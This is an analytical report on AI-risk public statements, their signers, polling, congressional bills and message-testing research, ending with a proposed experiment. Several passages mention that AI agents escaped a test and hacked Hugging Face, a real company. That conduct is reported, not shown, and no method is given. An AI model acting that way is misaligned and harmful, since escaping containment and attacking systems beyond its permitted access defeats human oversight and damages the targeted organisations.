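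*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of more than 40 organisations, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Unions and progressive groups appear to outnumber conservative ones. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Ralph Nader, Bengio and Russell endorsed it as individuals.

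The drafters attracted a wide range of signatories by including something for everyone, whereas the 2023 sentence on extinction did so by saying very little. A teachers' union may care about children and jobs but have no view on AI personhood, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would fight for any particular principle. Still, this list is probably the most useful of the six as a sign of political support, because it resembles the lobbying coalitions of unlike interests that Lorenz found congressional committees more willing to act for.

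Five days after the declaration appeared, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Five days is too short for the declaration to have caused this, and the state and the institute had presumably been talking for some time. The institute was also running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. If opinion or policy changes in those states, it will be hard to tell whether the endorsers or the advertisements caused the change. After the midterm elections in November, the institute published a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning", but many factors affect Senate results.

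The signers of Team Human, a 2026 campaign run with the Center for AI Safety, are led by YouTube creators rather than experts. These creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them and include the engineer and inventor Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. The campaign's two-sentence statement, *#TeamHuman*, says that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

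Most of these creators are not known for their politics, so the campaign reaches a broad audience without pairing left and right. Their reasons for signing vary. Joseph's Machines cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI models escaped a test and hacked a real company, Jenny Hoyos is worried about misinformation, and Lindsay Nikole signed partly to protect the environment. The campaign's page also proposes tracking AI chips and creating an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. But people sign only the pledge's two sentences, so a lawmaker can't assume that they also want chip tracking.

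### What put AI on the agenda in September 2026

The biggest surge of attention to AI risk in these years seems to have started with a resignation rather than an open letter. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. His post spread widely, and within days the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credit the surge to Coxon and the company heads. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which has organised several statements and would have good reason to credit them if it could.

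About 1,337 employees of AI companies then asked the US government to help them pace progress, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter. The list had almost no political balance, but its signers were asking for limits on their own employers, so their signatures are informative for the same reason a reluctant expert's signature is.

The United Nations General Assembly opened later that month. *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the results. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that countries needed to cooperate. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

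These calls resemble what the signers of the superintelligence statement and Team Human wanted, but there were more immediate causes. That week, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were failing and cited the summer's hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous work. Without the earlier statements, leaders might have had less ready-made language for their demands, but nobody can say whether they would have made fewer demands.

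### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power.

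About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. They include three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism. Few of the best-known signers work on AI safety, and mathematicians with a Fields Medal have no special knowledge of a company's pledges as a result of winning it.

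Unusually, the signers included both people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Hendrycks, another signer, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". McKibben, Hendrycks and the lawyer Laurence Tribe had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, as had Amodei.

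This breadth is weaker evidence than it looks, because both camps already had a grievance against Anthropic. Sacks, who did not sign, has repeatedly accused the company of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to decline to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, urging Washington not to restrict models that anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both signed it. Several signers of the November statement work on open-source AI, so their opposition to Anthropic is unsurprising.

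The statement's wording allowed for these differences. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while accelerationists say it lobbied for bills that were too strict, and both can call that "self-serving regulation". The statement mentions the danger of self-improving AI only as something Anthropic warns about, so signers need not believe in it. It also proposes no laws, so both camps can sign it even though they would want opposite ones.

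*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) argues that a company that builds a dangerous technology because it expects to do so more safely than its rivals must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that force that choice. Soares thinks Anthropic has not done this, though he is unsure whether building the technology for that reason is wrong in itself.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the November statement point by point. Ten days after the statement appeared, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company wanted "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. In October, Amodei had replied to similar charges from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who listed nine actions that he thought inconsistent with the company's stated concern about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,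 2026) reproduces the exchange.

Amodei argued that a company can do far more to raise the whole industry's standards if it is at the frontier. He also listed steps that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as supporting California's safety law, strictly filtering dangerous biology and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He conceded that the company had handled some matters badly, including a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. He defended removing its unilateral commitments to pause, saying this was necessary for flexibility. The two sides agree that Anthropic changed its pledges but disagree about whether it was right to. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepts that several of the steps Amodei listed involved such losses but still judges its safety culture inadequate.

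The share offering went ahead and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nolan reports that the company's value closed the first day at about $1.76 trillion and later fell towards $1 trillion. The rise came the day after the statement and the fall followed within days, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the statement either raised or lowered the company's value.

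### How the texts and the lists compare

An organiser can gain signers by asking for less, but these statements show that it also matters whom the request would burden.

| Statement | Could anyone check whether the request was met? | Main mixture of signers | Signers with most reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes, it set a threshold and a minimum length | AI researchers and technology executives | Heads of AI companies |
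| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | No | Rival companies and countries | Heads of AI companies |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | The ban, yes, but not the conditions for lifting it | Left and right, experts and celebrities, clergy | Allies of Trump |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Some principles, such as labels for bots | Left-wing and right-wing organisations | Conservative groups wary of regulation |
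| Team Human, 2026 | Only roughly, since it gives no speed or date | YouTube creators with varied concerns | Few |
| Against Anthropic, November 2026 | No, it asks readers to reject a company's conduct | People who fear AI and people who want it faster | Few, since both camps had grievances |

The pause letter was too specific for Gates and Altman, but they signed the vaguer one-sentence statement. The superintelligence statement asked for more than the pause letter had, yet it collected four times as many signatures from a much broader political range. Conservatives and clergy, who would have given up nothing, signed it, but the company heads, who would have had to stop their own work, did not. A strong request can therefore be popular if somebody else has to comply with it. Signatures from people who would have to comply are the most informative, and the 2023 texts had more of them.

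### What Congress had before it in December 2026

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

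- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

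Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, so support in Congress is much less mixed than the lists Bannon and Beck have signed. The proposals fall well short of prohibiting superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capabilities comes closest to the slowdown Team Human wants, but it would be a national power, not an international agreement.

Some of these measures appeared in the 2023 pause letter, whose signers asked for a dedicated regulator, audits and liability. This is weak evidence that the letter influenced the proposals, because Altman asked the Senate for licensing that same spring and many researchers wanted similar rules. Better evidence would be a provision that only one statement's signers had proposed, or a legislator who changed position soon after reading a statement. Neither is apparent in the three proposals. The hacking incidents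 of summer 2026 and the company heads' calls for a slowdown are at least as likely to have prompted them.

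## What the evidence implies for communicating AI risk

The findings from climate change and vaccines apply only partly to AI. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so no statement can truthfully claim something like 97% agreement. Most Americans already worry about AI, but few count it among their main concerns. Democrats and Republicans want some of the same safeguards but differ over how serious the danger is and how far the government should go, so a politically mixed list of signers would help some statements more than others.

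### How far AI researchers agree

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

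By contrast, when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or job losses (7%). Most (87%) thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and for asking only for a probability, which hides how uncertain researchers are. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. These are fair objections to reading 5% as a measurement of the danger. But their own question can understate concern about extinction, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of it may still name misinformation, which is already happening. They also counted worries about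 controlling AI separately, at 4%, and some of those answers may express the same fear.

Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited to the two surveys took part, and those who did may not be typical. Both also predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026, so researchers' opinions may have changed since.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with various claims. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both. An organiser could truthfully quote the 77% and an opponent the 43%.

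Field found two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety, and Field concludes that the AI safety community should explain its basic concepts better. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

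Some experts also disagreed in public. The day after the 2023 extinction statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

None of the figures on catastrophic risk reaches the 82% that counted as a consensus in the 43 pooled experiments. Publishing a lower figure could backfire, as it did with climate change, if the public assumes more agreement than exists.

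Experts may agree more on narrower claims. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the public's wish for more regulation. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a scientific society for AI, 77% of whom put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing human-level AI. Most of those members favored caution, but that doesn't show that most of them think AI might kill everyone.

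### A worried public with other priorities

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said keeping it under human control should be a government priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In June, 56% of 1,007 likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In another survey, 65% of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

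Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher. Some of them may not really believe the answer they gave, because someone who truly expected to die from AI would probably care more about it.

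Public opinion of AI also changes quickly. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), in September 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. A month later, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, even though the September warnings from Coxon and the company heads had been in the news. Some of that change could be noise.

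A message saying that experts are worried therefore has little room to increase worry, as with the climate message in Germany. A statement might do more by making people rank AI higher among their concerns. The climate experiments mostly measured belief, worry and support for action, so they provide little evidence on whether it would.

### Where the parties divide

The partisan gap on AI risk depends on the question asked. In July 2026, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to see AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious.

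| Poll, 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
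| YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Large majorities of both parties see some risk from AI and want an off switch, which respondents can support without giving anything up. The parties differ more on how serious the risk is and on whether a government run by Republicans has done enough. Each poll used its own sample, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

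Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. The centre correctly calls this the least polarised of the eight issues, but a 65-point gap is still large.

Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. Republicans had a small lead in a September poll for the *New York Times* (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), and Democrats had a small lead in Navigator's October poll. In Labow's poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

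There are some signs that Republicans and Democrats are moving further apart on AI. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, so part of the change is specific to particular companies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has also argued against slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. A party leader's position can change supporters' opinions more than an argument does, so Trump's could weaken Republican voters' support for the safeguards most of them now favor.

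### What splits legislators

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) studied how American state politicians dealt with AI before it became a national argument. It surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022, only about 2% of those invited. Among respondents, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

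The researchers also followed four laws through state legislatures. Idaho's law covered software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some Republicans objected. The supporters then dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias and asked only that the public be able to inspect it, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, members of both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants when AI assessed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring employers to report applicants' race.

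Experts may help to keep an issue out of party politics. Legislators of both parties ranked academics second of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical implications. In Colorado, no academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for a bill to restrict facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. But ten insurance associations had opposed the first bill and only two witnesses opposed the second, so the academics' testimony may not explain the difference in votes.

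Republican politicians may since have become more willing to regulate. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but that most Republicans favoured it by 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reports that six Democratic-run and eight Republican-run states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026.

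AI is therefore in a better position than climate policy. Guisinger and Saunders found that an expert's party hardly mattered on questions that did not yet divide the parties, so a statement asking for an off switch probably doesn't need conservative signers to persuade conservative voters. Even on who should set safety standards, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred the government to the companies. Legislators were more divided than that over regulation in 2022. If they still are, a politically mixed list of signers may be more useful with them than with voters.

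### Direct tests of messages about AI

Six recent studies tested messages about AI, but four had no control group, so they can't show how far a message changed anyone's mind.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments and is the closest study to the climate research. Telling people that scientists agreed raised their perceived consensus, which went with more favourable beliefs and more hope. Through these changes, the message increased support for AI research and willingness to tell others about it. Belief mattered more when scientists seemed bad at working together, and hope mattered more when they seemed good at it. Like the gateway belief model, this explanation depends partly on correlations between people's answers. The message was also good news, and people may respond differently when scientists agree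 that something is dangerous.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared messengers directly. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four texts, in which either a scientist or a news outlet described AI as good or bad for the environment. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

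| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger barely affected these ratings, and changed only one of the many other outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. But both texts drew on scientific findings, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when no scientists support a claim. The content affected beliefs far more than support for policy. The negative texts moved support for regulating AI companies by only about 5 points on another 200-point scale.

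### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, tested which risks would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and each person saw every message about three times.

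Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Within the jobs and children themes, plain descriptions of a risk did better than appeals to consensus, which is discouraging for a statement that relies mainly on its list of names.

Forced choices show which message people prefer, not whether it changes what they think or do. Someone can find a warning about jobs more compelling than one about extinction and do nothing about either. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower the theme's average. An odd message about an AI therapist did this for mental health, and a badly worded one could have done the same for extinction.

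In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious tested longer scripts on liberal and conservative focus groups, whose members turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

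For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's model escaping its test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard the story, and they found the warnings much more believable with it. The firm also changed other lines, acknowledging in one how much the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, so the improvement can't be attributed to the story alone. Engagious had no control group and did not report the number of participants, so the result is suggestive at best.

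The conservatives' reaction counts against the theory that signers are persuasive when they have reason not to sign, since executives have reason not to warn against their own products. Perhaps the conservatives suspected the executives of having something to gain, as some critics of the 2023 statement did.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey of almost 6,200 people that also used famous names. Respondents agreed more with Pope Leo XIV's claim that AI must serve the human good and Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI is a threat than with investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be among the best things people have ever made. Each name came with a different claim, so it is impossible to tell whether people preferred the speaker or the claim. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and endorsed the Pro-Human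 AI Declaration.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

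The roughly 180 attendees had chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them are missing from the comparison. There was also no control group, so some of the rise could reflect a wish to agree with the speaker. Still, Guisinger and Saunders also found the largest shifts on questions where few people had a settled view.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

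In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and then why. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed. (An earlier, more representative poll had found 59% in favour and 26% against.)

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
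|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |

People could give more than one reason. Many objected to comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which the sentence names. Some of these people thought AI was dangerous, but less so than pandemics or nuclear war. Younger people were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% compared with 28%), and many mentioned climate change.

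The most common reasons people gave were about what the statement said. Adding more Republican signers would not answer someone who thinks climate change is more urgent, but arguments about timing might. Events since 2023 have probably weakened the "not yet" objection. However, people don't always know why they hold a view, and the researchers did not weight their online panel to match the population.

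### Writing or judging a statement

A writer should report the share of experts who agree only if someone has measured it, as the Czech Medical Chamber did. For AI, an organiser could send the exact wording of a statement to every author at a major machine learning conference, then publish how many people they asked, how many answered and how many disagreed. If only half agree, the text should not claim that "experts" want something, however famous the signers are. Readers can judge a statement the same way, by asking how many people declined to sign it.

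Politically mixed signers are worth recruiting mainly when a question divides the parties or might soon. A warning that companies can't yet control their most powerful systems has support in both parties, so finding six well-known conservatives to sign it might take months and add little. Mixed signers are more worth recruiting for a proposal to require a federal licence to train such systems, because it involves the size of government, which split legislators in 2022. Recruiting them early may also be worthwhile if a party leader is starting to take sides, though no experiment has tested whether this keeps an issue from becoming partisan. Labelling signers by party could draw attention to a division most readers had not noticed.

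A statement should specify the action it calls for. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were wary of "more regulation" but accepted particular measures, such as requiring laboratories to report dangerous incidents. Specific wording also prevents misleading claims of public support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents can therefore both cite the same poll.

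Some experts will refuse to sign a statement that makes a specific demand, just as Idaho's bill lost some support because of its bias requirement. An organiser should decide beforehand which sentence is essential, and keep it even if a reluctant expert then declines to sign.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to win broader rules, such as safety testing and outside audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning only parental controls for chatbots. Signers whose real fear is extinction would then have used their credibility on a different issue. Signers who believe extinction is possible should say so, even though a message about children would be more popular.

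### The missing experiment

There is no experiment on experts' politics for AI either. The nearest study is by Meijuan Zhang (2026), who showed 635 Chinese adults posts about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The sources had no party labels, and with about 106 people per source, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

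A better test needs one text, for example: "Advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Companies should have to tell the government whenever one of their systems breaks out of a test." Twelve real experts would sign it, six known to be on the left and six on the right. Researchers would then randomly assign people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to one of five groups:

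1. No statement.
2. The statement with all twelve names and no mention of politics.
3. The statement with the six left-wing names, labelled.
4. The statement with the six right-wing names, labelled.
5. The statement with all twelve names, labelled.

Every version would be true if it introduced the names with "signers include". The mixed list is longer because it keeps every name from the reader's own side. The researchers could check whether length alone persuades by adding a group that sees twelve names from the reader's own side.

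The number of people an experiment needs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. An experiment has *80% power* if it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect size (d) | Where researchers found an effect of this size | People per group | Five groups |
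|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Belief that climate change is happening, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* | 4,400 | 22,000 |
| 0.10 | Belief that humans are the main cause, same test | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 0.12 | Belief, 43 pooled experiments | 1,100 | 5,500 |

The effects in the table compare a message with no message. The difference between two lists of names under the same text could easily be smaller, so 4,400 people per group is a sensible minimum. Democrats who see the left-wing names and Republicans who see the right-wing names together make up 4,400 people reading their own side's list, and the rest of those two groups make up 4,400 reading the other side's. Researchers can therefore compare own-side, other-side, mixed and unlabelled lists without recruiting more people. Testing whether the two parties react differently would take several times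 as many.

Participants should rate how likely a catastrophe is, how strongly they support the reporting rule and where AI ranks among their concerns. They should also guess the signers' politics, because readers may assume that the unlabelled list leans to one side. Offering them the chance to message their member of Congress would measure behaviour. Testing whether the effect lasts would be much harder. If 40% of an effect of 0.06 remained after a month, detecting the remainder would take about 27,000 people per group.

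If the mixed list beats the list from the reader's own side, opponents' names persuade, and recruiting them is worth some compromise. If those two lists do equally well and both beat the other side's list, readers are looking for names from their own side, and an organiser can choose whichever is more convenient, one mixed letter or two separate ones. If the unlabelled list does as well as any other, the simplest course is to leave out the signers' politics. If all the lists do equally well, groups this large would rule out differences of more than about 0.04, and organisers could stop worrying about balance for this kind of text, at least for its effect on the public.

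The researchers should repeat the experiment with a demand that divides the parties, such as a federal licence for training the most powerful systems. A political mix of experts could easily be useless for promoting a reporting rule that both parties already like but valuable for promoting a licence.
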